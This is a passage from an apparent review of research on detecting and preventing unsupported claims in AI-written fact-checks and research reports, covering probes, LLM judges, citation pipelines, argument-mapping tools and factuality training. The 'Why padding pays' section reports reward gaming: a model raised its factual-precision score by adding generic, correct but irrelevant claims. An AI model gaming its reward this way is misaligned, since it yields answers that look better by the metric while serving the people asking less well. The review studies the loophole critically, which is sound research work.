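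Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested probes on the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Claude 4.5 labelled more than 200,000 single-sentence reasoning steps, and people reviewed a sample. The method takes a weighted average of each sentence's token activations, giving the last token e (about 2.7) times the weight of the first because later tokens carry more of what the sentence has said.

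The usual measure for such classifiers is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty sentence gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 50%. The probes reached 87.8% for Llama, 86.7% for Qwen and 93.3% for the DeepSeek model. Their accuracy on the DeepSeek model was 92.7%, but only 14% of its steps were faulty, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would have been 86% accurate.

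On Llama, the probe's AUC fell from about 89% in the first third of the reasoning to 82% in the last. But at a fixed alarm threshold, it caught more than 80% of the faulty steps in the last third and only about a third of those in the first. Lu and colleagues attribute this to early errors being rarer and leaving weaker traces. Missing early errors would be a problem in a long article, because later sentences can build on them.

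Lu and colleagues' data also apply to unsupported argument. Claude labelled each step for whether it introduced an error and for whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong. For Llama, 39% of steps introduced an error, but 59% belonged to reasoning that had already gone wrong. At least a fifth of the steps therefore introduced no error but continued faulty reasoning, and a detector that examines each sentence alone would miss them. Lu and colleagues trained a second probe to detect whether the reasoning so far had gone wrong, and it classified 78% of the reasoning chains correctly as they unfolded.

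Findings from reasoning chains may not apply to articles, and probing a commercial model requires access to its activations. Probes and semantic entropy also measure properties of the model, not whether sources support the text. A model can be certain of a true statement and cite the wrong source for it, and neither method would detect the error.

### Testing the link between evidence and conclusion

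A direct test of an argument would find the evidence for each conclusion and check whether the conclusion follows from it. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) does this for peer reviews of scientific papers. For example, a reviewer might want to reject a paper because many studies have already covered its topic. The warrant, which links this evidence to the conclusion, is that well-studied topics do not deserve another paper, and an author could reasonably dispute it.

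The method works in four steps:

1. People or a trained model mark the claims in a review and the evidence for each.
2. GPT-OSS-120B writes a warrant that would connect each claim to its evidence.
3. A smaller model, which learned from 450 warrants that people had labelled, accepts or rejects the result. After a rejection, GPT-OSS tries again, and the smaller model judges up to three attempts.
4. GPT-5 rates the plausibility of the accepted warrant from 1 to 4, and the program multiplies the rating by 0.25.

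A claim without evidence scores 0. The final score is the average over all claims, multiplied by the number of words in the review:

> WarrantScore = (sum of warrant ratings / number of claims) × length in words

Its predecessor, SubstanScore, gives a full point to every claim that has evidence, without examining the link between the two. Mori and colleagues compared both scores with human ratings in two collections of reviews. In SubstanReview, three people rated how well 50 reviews backed up their claims. In RottenReview, people rated 509 reviews for objectivity. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the score puts the reviews in the same order as the human ratings.

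| Measure | SubstanReview | RottenReview |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the review alone | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| SubstanScore | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| WarrantScore with random ratings | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| WarrantScore | 0.82 | 0.27 |

The main comparison is 0.82 for WarrantScore against 0.70, but counting words gives 0.77, and replacing GPT-5's ratings with random ones gives 0.79. A difference of 0.03 over 50 reviews is weak evidence that the ratings measure anything. RottenReview is a better test because the random version does clearly worse there, which suggests that GPT-5's ratings carry some information, but word count still does better than WarrantScore on that dataset.

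WarrantScore multiplies its ratings by length, which is a mistake for any text that a model might write. When Mori and colleagues appended a summary of each review to the review itself, adding no content, the average WarrantScore rose from 105 to 175. Without the multiplication, the average rose only from 0.26 to 0.27, so only the ratings are worth keeping.

Another rule works against the purpose of the method. If GPT-OSS can't produce an acceptable warrant in three attempts, the program counts the evidence as supporting the claim and gives it the full point, even though these claim-evidence pairs deserve the most suspicion.

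The largest problem with using WarrantScore for fact-checking is that the method supplies the warrant itself. Given the verdict "false" and the date the lanes opened, GPT-OSS would probably write that a measure can't prevent deaths before it exists, and GPT-5 would presumably give that warrant a 4. The bare list would then get the top score for reasoning that its readers never saw. WarrantScore can show that evidence could support a conclusion, but someone still has to check that the text explains how.

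*Beyond Verdicts* avoided this problem because GPT-5 had to copy the connecting premise from the explanation and could not supply a missing one. The paper's panel rated relevance (whether the evidence bears on the claim) and sufficiency (whether there is enough of it). Evidence can be relevant without being sufficient, as the survey of similar cities is for refuting the bus-lane claim. The opening date, with a little arithmetic, is both.

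A score that depends on agreement about warrants will be noisy even with human judges. Mori and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which two experts assessed warrants for everyday arguments and accepted 61.7% of those that GPT-4 wrote but only 45.5% of those that people wrote.

### One claim at a time or the whole text

An LLM judge can also grade a whole text at once. It could in principle notice a missing argument, although the judge in the QRAFT study rated machine-written articles much higher than fact-checkers did. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two approaches under matched conditions. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct but incomplete answer counted as only partially supported.

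Four prompts differed in what the judge had to split into claims: the candidate answer, the reference, both, or neither. When it split neither, the judge assessed the whole answer against a short list of criteria. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1 on 400 answers from each of three question sets.

| What the judge splits into claims | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 97.75% | 56.50% | 92.75% |
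| Nothing | 96.75% | 72.00% | 99.75% |
| The reference | 97.25% | 93.25% | 99.50% |
| Both | 98.00% | 80.25% | 98.75% |

Splitting the answer into claims, as FActScore and its successors do, was weakest on the two datasets where completeness mattered. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, because it verified the claims in each answer but had no list of what was missing. Splitting the reference provided that list, and the figure rose to 87%. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the answer was competitive, and significantly better than the whole-answer prompt for two of the four judges.

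The test favours splitting the reference, though. Zhang made the incomplete ASQA answers by keeping the first half of the reference's list of answers, and the complete answers were exact copies of the reference. Checking the reference item by item is therefore almost the same procedure that created the labels. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted correct but partial ones as supported, splitting the answer did slightly better than the whole-answer prompt for all three judges tested, and splitting the reference did worst. In one case, the answer gave the correct date on which states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage through Congress, so whether the answer is incomplete depends on what the reader wanted to know.

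The method for checking an article depends on the kind of error at issue. Splitting the article into individual facts and checking them finds false statements. Splitting a trusted reference, such as a professional fact-check of the same claim, and looking for each fact in the article finds evidence that the article omitted. Both methods compare individual facts, so neither tests whether the facts support the verdict.

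### Judging whole reports

Reports by deep research agents are harder to check because each claim may depend on a source that also needs checking. The simplest evaluations score each pair of claim and source. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), an LLM judge gives a pair 1 if the source fully supports the claim, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. A report with one pair of each kind averages 0, the same as a report in which all three are partial, so the evaluation also gives the share of pairs with full support. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) separately checks whether the links cited by 14 models work, whether the pages are on topic, and whether they support the facts. Models found the last of these hardest and differed most on it.

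Checks like these cover only sentences with a citation, but writers often cite a source once and rely on it for a page. *DEER* (2025) therefore traces an uncited claim back to a source named earlier in the report, sometimes several sections before, and checks the claim against that source.

#### CompareDR

In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores each research report against fixed requirements for the task, then compares two reports on the same question for the quality of their reasoning, synthesis and writing. The benchmark has 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with 360 reports from nine systems and 1,099 human-reviewed criteria. GPT-5.5 does most of the judging.

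When the judge meets a factual claim that could change its score, it can request a check, which returns separate answers to two questions. One is whether the cited source supports the claim, judged only from that source. The other is whether the claim is true, for which the checker may search further. The instructions forbid using new sources to rescue a bad citation. The two answers can differ in either direction:

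| Sentence in the bus-lane article | Cited source supports it | True |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths fell to 20 in 2025 (police statistics). | yes | yes |
| Deaths fell to 20 in 2025 (transport notice). | no | yes |
| Deaths fell to 12 in 2025 (a newspaper that misprinted the figure). | yes | no |
| Bus lanes cut deaths by a third (police statistics). | no | unknown |

In one case, a report by Gemini described the temperatures and aroma recovery of a machine for removing alcohol from wine, but the scientific study it cited was about a different machine, which had no moving parts and ran under different conditions. The check lowered the score for evidence from 4 to 3 out of 5. The checker also sometimes lowered a score by mistake because a source would not load, although its instructions stated that a failed load proves nothing.

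To validate the method, a reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which systems wrote them. CompareDR agreed with the reviewer on 69 pairs. GPT-5.5 with a simple prompt to compare the two reports agreed on 67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CompareDR still agreed on 69 pairs without the results of the factual checks in its scoring. Agreement on the quality of evidence was 59%, the lowest of the five aspects. This does not prove that the checker was wrong, because these are one person's preferences and a hurried reader might miss a misused source.

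A second experiment comes closer to testing argument. The researchers had a model rewrite 40 reports to make each one better, worse or no different, mostly by changing the analysis, qualifications, synthesis and presentation while keeping the factual material. Such changes should barely affect a claim-by-claim score. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge, CompareDR recognised 32 of 40 improvements but only 19 of 40 degradations. For the revisions that targeted reasoning, it got 32 of 56 right, compared with about 19 expected from guessing among three options. CompareDR's result is a generous estimate because the researchers chose the threshold for "no different" on the same revisions.

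A product that scores higher than another for reasoning can score lower for evidence. LongCat's research agent scored 7.8 points higher than ChatGPT Deep Research for reasoning and 2.5 points lower for evidence, and their totals were within half a point of each other.

#### The whole chain

A cited claim in a report is well supported only if the citation points to a real source, a passage in that source supports the claim, and the source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, found no benchmark that checks all three conditions together.

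*DEER* comes close, since it scores factual accuracy, citation support and the reliability of references. But it averages each measure separately, so its results don't show how many claims pass every test. If 80% of a report's claims pass each of four tests, the share that pass all four could be anything from 20% to 80%. A reader who relies on a particular sentence needs to know whether that sentence passes all of them.

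### What each method can and cannot catch

Detection methods miss different errors, so combining them helps more than refining one. A newsroom with little time could run a claim-by-claim check and have a person read the argument.

| Method | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Checking atomic claims | Invented studies, wrong figures | Omissions, missing warrants |
| Rubric of required points | Omissions, wrong order, a missing argument that the rubric's author foresaw | Anything the author did not foresee |
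| Semantic entropy | Guesses that change from one attempt to the next | Errors that the model repeats consistently, wrong citations |
| Probes on activations | Sentences written in a state that resembles known errors | Confident errors, wrong citations, anything from a model with closed weights |
| WarrantScore | Evidence with only a weak connection to the conclusion | A sound warrant that the text never states |
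| Relevance and sufficiency ratings | Evidence that is beside the point or too thin | False evidence, unless someone checks the facts as well |
| Splitting a trusted reference | Evidence that the text passed over | False additions, new claims that have no reference |
| Whole-text LLM judge | Some omissions and some weak reasoning | Many flaws in fluent prose |
| Separate checks of citation and truth | Real sources cited for things they do not contain | Claims that nobody selected for checking |
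| Judging again without the evidence | Verdicts that come from memory | A poor explanation of a verdict that does depend on the evidence |

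## Changing how the text is written

Detectors find faults after the model has written them. The methods below try to prevent faults by changing what the model reads, the order in which it works, or how much of the text it controls. They don't change the model's weights, so a newsroom can use them with a commercial model that it can't retrain.

### Retrieval, and citing afterwards

Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent claims, but the model can still ignore the passages it receives. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) split the answers of web-searching assistants into atomic claims and compared each claim with the pages the assistant had cited or found. Between 30% and 46% of the claims were supported by the citation directly after them. The answers also drew on pages cited elsewhere, on search results the assistant never cited, and on memorised knowledge.

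A model can also misreport a page that it cites. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of deep research agents on investment reports, found that readers can't verify 10% to 20% of claims from the citations. One report stated that the UK competition authority closed its investigation of Amazon's marketplace in February 2024, but the government's case page that it linked to lists the closing date as 3 November.

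Some systems treat citation as a separate step. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared models that cite as they write with models that add or check citations after drafting. Citing afterwards covered more of the text, but citing during writing was more precise. Retrieval quality mattered most in both cases.

Finding the exact supporting passage also seems easier after the text is written. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a system that must cite both a document and a passage within it. On the question set ASQA, a separate matching step after writing raised the score for picking the right passages from 12.80 to 61.87 out of 100. On another set, 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two of five documents, so document order evidently influences what a model cites.

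These results cover citations only. A passage that a program attaches afterwards can save the reader a search, but the citation is still post-rationalised.

A system can also repair the draft. In *Wyvern* (2026), one set of agents writes a report and another splits it into atomic claims, compares each with summaries of the cited references, and rewrites or deletes the unsupported ones. QRAFT's simulated editor worked similarly. It cut stray links, but the argument was still worse than a fact-checker's. Deletion removes invented claims, but it can also remove conclusions the writer drew from several sources.

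Another option is to send doubtful claims to a person. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) tests an agent that labels how each piece of evidence relates to a claim and marks the cases that the author should review. It chose the right relation for 67.6% of 2,335 claim-evidence pairs and caught 88.5% of the cases that needed review, so it is more useful for flagging cases than for labeling them.

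### Choosing the evidence first

The opposite approach is to choose the evidence before writing anything. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, split the work into three steps:

1. The model copies out the passages that bear on the task.
2. It sorts them into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. It writes one sentence at a time from that sentence's group, with the earlier sentences in view.

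Each group then serves as the citation for its sentence. A reader checking the bus-lane article would see the line with the 20 deaths instead of the whole police report.

Slobodkin and colleagues tested this on an early version of Google's Gemini against a prompt that made the same model cite whole documents as it wrote. They timed people as they judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence.

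| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Cite while writing | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions | Evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Summarising several documents | Cite while writing | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summarising several documents | Evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

Both tasks clearly took less time. Summaries had lower support partly because the test was stricter, since a short extract is less likely than the whole document to contain a given detail. About 42% of the sentences that failed had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same source sentence or the next one. The model could see the surrounding text as it wrote and borrowed from it.

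*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) made the plan more explicit. GPT-4o first writes a small computer program for each sentence of the answer. The program lists the source sentences to use and the operations to apply to them (paraphrase, compress, merge or copy). The system then runs the program, with a model carrying out each operation, and cites every source sentence it used.

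On ASQA, the combined score for citation recall and precision was 87.1, compared with 62.7 for a model that cited whole documents as it wrote. On a second question set it rose from 55.4 to 94.4, although GPT-4o was both the writer and the judge there. The design guarantees that every sentence has a citation, whereas 25.8% and 40.0% of sentences had none before. The answers got slightly worse, and the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text fell from 44% to 41% on ASQA.

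Evidence-first writing also makes citations more faithful, because the model writes from the passages it cites. It can't rule out post-rationalisation, though, because the planner can still select only passages that agree with what it remembers.

The method does little to improve the argument. Merging can put the lanes' opening date and the death figures into one sentence. But each operation is supposed to produce only what its input supports, so the method can't add a warrant that no document states. Even if every step worked perfectly, the result could still be a well-cited list of facts with no argument connecting them.

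*CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans the whole answer by drawing a map that links each unit to its supporting documents, then writes from the map. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on three sets of long-form questions, but the researchers had to train a model to draw the map.

### Fixing the claims before the prose

A model can still turn well-chosen evidence into the wrong statement. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, therefore leave the model almost nothing to decide. Their method, claim-locked reporting, starts from statistics that someone has already computed:

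1. A program turns the results into a ledger of claims. Each entry has a pointer to the result, the numbers, the direction of the effect and the strongest wording allowed.
2. A second program checks each entry against a list of known risks. It can weaken the wording or ban the claim, but never strengthen it.
3. Code prints the numbers, tables and directions.
4. The language model writes the connecting sentences.

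One of their examples is a brain-scan study that found 10,041 connections between brain regions that differed between obese and normal-weight people. Only 8 remained after an adjustment for body mass index. Because body mass index defined the groups, the group label added almost no further information. A writer who reported the 10,041 differences as an independent effect of obesity would draw the wrong conclusion from a correct number. The ledger stores both numbers as one claim and lists "independent obesity effect" as a forbidden phrase.

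Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote reports on clinical trials using seven methods, and reviewers read 120 reports from each method. Among reports that stated a clear direction, claim-locked reporting reversed the trial's finding in none of 116, while the other six methods reversed it in 5.6% to 14.3% of cases. The design of claim-locked reporting nearly guarantees zero reversals, because the correct direction goes straight from the ledger into the text. More surprisingly, the other methods had the same record and still reported increases as decreases.

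Claim-locked reporting was the only method that never reversed a result, but FActScore ranked it last, at 0.55 against 0.77 to 0.86 for the other methods. One correct report of a rise from 2.77 to 5.76 scored 0 because it expressed the direction through the numbers and not in words that matched the source. Another report reversed its trial's finding but scored 1.00 because it reused the right figures.

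Claim-locked reporting prevents invention and protects one part of the argument, the qualifier. However, people must write the claim types and the list of risks for each field, and any error in the statistics goes straight into the report. The trial test also left out results that showed no difference. The method would be harder to apply to a fact-check, where the evidence is mostly prose. A model would have to build the ledger, and the system would then lock in that model's misreadings.

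Two designs for research agents apply the idea more loosely. In *EviGraph* (2026), the agent keeps a graph of its evidence, and the instructions let the writing model state a finding only if a complete chain of validated steps supports it. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), the agent keeps its outline separate from a graph of what it has learned, ties both to numbered pieces of evidence, and writes each section from the pieces linked to it. A graph can record how facts from different sources relate, which QRAFT's separate notes tend to lose, but in both designs a model still writes the sentences.

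### A verdict calculated by code

The ledger can also determine the verdict. In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues published a controlled test of a procedure they call a Tribunal, in which models propose and check findings and ordinary code derives the verdict. They tested whether it worked better than using the same amount of computation to run a larger model or to ask one model several times.

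The experiment used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Of the 300, 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. Every procedure got the same passages for each claim, usually eight short ones. Some were evidence that annotators had collected for the claim, and the rest came from other claims on related topics. No procedure could search for more, so differences in the results can't come from better searching.

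The Tribunal has four roles:

| Role | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | The claim and the passages | Findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation |
| Challenger | The same, without the Advocate's reply | Counter-evidence and missing qualifications, with quotations |
| Auditor | The claim, the passages and the quotations | Its own reading of what each quotation establishes |
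| Synthesis | The verdict and its findings | An explanation |

The Auditor isn't told who proposed a quotation or whether the proposer meant it to support or refute the claim. Code checks that each quotation occurs in the cited passage, and enters a finding in the ledger only if the Auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's and no other rule blocks it.

Fixed rules then determine the verdict from the ledger. The verdict is "refuted" if the ledger holds only findings against the claim, "supported" if it holds only findings in favour, and "conflicting" if it holds unresolved findings on both sides. If the ledger is empty, the Tribunal abstains. The citations also come from the ledger, so no model can add a source at the end.

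#### More roles, more readings or a larger model

The models were Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B. A judge here is one model that reads the packet once and answers. The third column counts every verdict other than "not enough information".

| Procedure | Right, of 300 | Decided | Decided verdicts that were right | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 46 |
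| Qwen 9B judge, majority of five readings | 196 | 212 | 77% | 192 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 111 |
| Qwen 9B judge, overruled by that Tribunal when it decides | 195 | – | – | 157 |
| Qwen 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 123 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% | 299 |
| Gemma 31B judge | 157 | 159 | 76% | 59 |
| Nemotron 30B judge | 99 | 79 | 72% | 18 |

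Letting the Tribunal overrule the 9B judge added nine right verdicts, and asking the judge five times added ten for a similar number of tokens, so adding roles worked no better than adding readings. Both gains are small, given that shuffling the passages between readings changed whether the answer was right on 8% of the claims.

On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had got right. It also got none of the 45 conflicting claims right. In each of the six versions that Pavlíček and colleagues tried, the Tribunal overturned six to eight correct verdicts, about twice the rate they had set in advance as acceptable.

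The larger Qwen judge (27B) got 30 fewer claims right than the smaller one (9B), mainly because it answered "not enough information" instead of deciding. For example, one claim names two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the packet contained a report of such a sentence, without the men's names. The 9B judge accepted the report as describing the same event, as the annotators had. The 27B and Gemma judges answered "not enough information", which is arguably what their instructions asked for.

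This is weak evidence against larger models in general. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompts on the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine, and switched off extended reasoning. All four models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The result does show that a newsroom can't assume a larger model will get more verdicts right from the same evidence.

The choice of Auditor affected the outcome more than the choice of proposers. Two Tribunals with the same Auditor model reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, while two with the same proposers but Auditors of different sizes did so on 72% to 75%. The 27B Auditor was as strict as the 27B judge. It accepted 68 supporting findings from the 9B proposers, while the 9B Auditor accepted 106.

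An Auditor from another company's model family did not provide an independent check. When the 27B Qwen judge was wrong and the Tribunal reached a verdict, the Tribunal was also wrong in 32 of 59 cases with a Gemma Auditor and 24 of 52 with a Qwen Auditor. On their own, the Gemma judge and the 27B Qwen judge made much the same mistakes, giving the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong.

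#### With the evidence withheld

Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages written for other claims. A procedure that depends on evidence should nearly always abstain in this test. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge decided 21. The 9B Tribunal decided 38, too close to the 9B judge's 43 to count as an improvement. With a 27B Auditor, the Tribunal decided 25, which is still no better than the 27B judge alone.

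Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the fact-checkers', which is more than random guessing would produce. The models may have remembered the answers, or some of the leftover passages may actually have been relevant to the claim.

At least one claim was judged against an irrelevant passage. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the passage, from an unrelated story, mentioned "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted the passage as evidence against the claim, the 9B Auditor agreed, and the code issued the verdict "refuted". The quotation passed the check because it was genuine, and no part of the procedure could detect that the passage was about a different statement.

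Rules in code can also make a system abstain when it should give a verdict. In one example, a claim put tourism's share of Kenya's economy at 24%, but three passages put it at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the single judges called the claim refuted, while all six Tribunals abstained. In the Tribunal that Pavlíček and colleagues describe in detail, the Auditor had agreed with the proposers, but a rule required any period used in a numerical comparison to appear in the claim, and the claim didn't include one.

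The Tribunal deals well with invented quotations, and the ledger guarantees that every citation points to a passage containing the quoted words. But the Tribunal did not reliably make verdicts depend on the evidence. Its effect on the argument is unknown, because the study scored only the verdicts and no independent reader rated the explanations. In an earlier run with web pages, the Tribunal corrected three of the judge's verdicts, but Pavlíček and colleagues found that two of those corrections rested on faulty reasoning. The evidence in the main study was also easier to work with than a fact-checker's, because the passages were short answers written by annotators instead of full web pages.

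### Letting people see and correct the parts

If neither a model nor a set of rules can be trusted to judge the argument, a person has to do it, and software can help by laying out its parts. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers.

Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the claims from each paper, and a text-similarity program finds sentences that may support them. After the model answers a question, Gemini splits the answer into claims and matches them with the papers' claims. The reader can then see which claims in the answer have a match in the papers, which have none, and which relevant claims the answer left out. Ordinary citations can't show omissions. The extraction found 88% of the marked claims in human-labelled medical abstracts and 62% of those in a second set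 labelled by a model.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words, one a synthesis of four papers on Mars missions and the other a defence of one of those papers against critics. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface in which clicking a sentence showed its source passage. The researchers varied which interface came first.

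| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drops in trust and usability are larger than chance would easily explain, but the other two differences are not. People trusted the model less but did not edit its text more. One participant "didn't make any edits to the text" and spent the time questioning the model instead.

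The study's conditions partly explain this. The suggested time was about 20 minutes per task, a new question took about 90 seconds to answer, and more than half the participants complained about time pressure. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for rushing, for entering gibberish or because delays had stopped them from using the tool. A more basic limitation is that the study counted how many words people changed, not whether they corrected the errors, so it can't show whether PaperTrail made the texts more accurate.

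PaperTrail addresses invented content, faulty citations and omissions. It borrows claims and evidence from Toulmin but doesn't display warrants, the reasoning that connects the two, so a reader can see that a sentence has a source but not why the source supports the claim.

GroundWork, a system by Vink and colleagues, uses the whole of Toulmin's model of argument. Qwen 2.5 14B extracts claims, grounds, warrants, backing (the support for a warrant), qualifiers and rebuttals from a set of documents and links each to its source passage. The user arranges them into an editable diagram. A language model can propose additions, but nothing enters the diagram until the user accepts it.

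In one of Vink and colleagues' three worked scenarios, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The diagram shows 16 pieces of evidence in favour and 4 against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies on mice. In the one large clinical trial, tumours shrank in 27.7% of patients on a combination that included the drug and 36.0% of those on the existing treatment alone. The case for the drug therefore rests on the warrant that what works in mice will work in people. No paper in the set states this warrant, and the system marks it as inferred. The researcher can reject it and narrow the claim to mice without disputing any of the experiments.

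In another scenario, a lawyer examines whether the US Air Force's failure to report a man's criminal record led to a mass shooting. When the lawyer sets aside one inspector's report, half of the supporting evidence disappears. This is a manual version of the test for evidence dependence, and it shows which source the conclusion depends on. However, it tests only the argument in the diagram, so it can't show whether the model relied on memory when it proposed parts of that argument.

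GroundWork deals with the argument more directly than the other methods here, but there is little evidence that it helps. The scenarios are demonstrations by its designers. The only outside users were four professionals (a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist), each in a guided session of about an hour. Nobody measured whether they reached better conclusions or found more errors, or compared the system with a plain chatbot.

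The lawyer explained that a ruling's weight depends on how recent it is and which court issued it, so one Supreme Court decision can outweigh several from lower courts. The diagram leaves out this weight, so it can mislead when it shows three items for a claim and one against it.

The data analyst had a different worry, that sorting documents is "my way of learning to understand those documents", and that a tool that does the sorting takes some of that away. Fact-checkers might have the same problem. An editor given a finished diagram of the bus-lane argument may approve it faster but be less likely to notice that the survey of similar cities never mentions speed limits.

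## Training models to be factual

Training tries to reduce a model's tendency to hallucinate, whereas plans, ledgers and diagrams work around it. Each answer used in training needs a score, and people can't score thousands of them by hand, so several research groups have used claim-counting checkers such as FActScore and VeriScore. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five of these training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent attempt to reproduce any of them, and none reproduced in full.

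### Five ways to score an answer

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary post-training often leads a model to make more false claims, and that training it on knowledge it doesn't already have can encourage hallucination. Presumably, a model that imitates answers it could not have written itself learns to state things it doesn't know.

FLAME changes both stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains the model on the model's own answers to factual prompts instead of human ones. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two answers to one prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. FLAME ranks answers to factual prompts by factual precision, the share of their claims that are supported, so a biography with 18 supported claims out of 20 ranks above one with 12 out of 20, and a biography with two out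 of two ranks above both.

FactAlign labels an answer good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average and bad otherwise. It trains on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which does not need pairs of answers. It also labels individual sentences, so one invented date need not count against the whole answer.

The other three methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and a program scores them. Two of these methods use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each score with the average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely.

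KnowRL trains models with GRPO on short questions. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. The reward also includes smaller terms for format and for facts in the model's reasoning. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is less than the 1 point for refusing whenever p is below two thirds. The scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues has the same break-even point when its confidence target is two thirds.

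FAITH estimates whether the model can answer a question correctly by sampling several answers and measuring how much they agree. It adds this estimate to the prompt and gives a reward between −2 and +2 that depends on the estimate. Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model.

The fifth method is the only one of the three that uses reinforcement learning on long answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed its reward, and Amatya and colleagues call it FactGRPO:

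> reward = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × J

S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues chose the version with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1 as their main model.

### Why padding pays

The 1 in S/(1 + T) prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also favours longer texts. At 80% precision, an answer with 5 claims scores 4/6 = 0.67 and one with 20 claims scores 16/21 = 0.76. The advantage soon levels off, since an answer with 100 claims would score only 0.79.

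Adding easy claims is a bigger loophole. Suppose a model writes ten claims about an obscure lawyer and four are supported, for a score of 4/11 = 0.36. If it adds ten safe statements about the legal profession, the score rises to 14/21 = 0.67. The judge's preference can add at most 0.1, so the padded answer gets a higher total even if the judge dislikes it.

Chen and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They added the judge to discourage such answers, then tested versions of the reward on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

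| What the reward includes | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Precision, judge and ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision received the lowest ratings from GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general, correct statements with little bearing on the question. DPO had the same problem. It reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the model trained with their chosen reward, but GPT-4o chose its answers only 37.8% of the time.

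*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail reward that checks the answer against retrieved documents. Adding true claims to an answer that already passes doesn't raise the reward, but any added claim could be wrong and make the answer fail, so the safest answer is a very short one. The training objective therefore also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original version.

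### The five methods in their own setups

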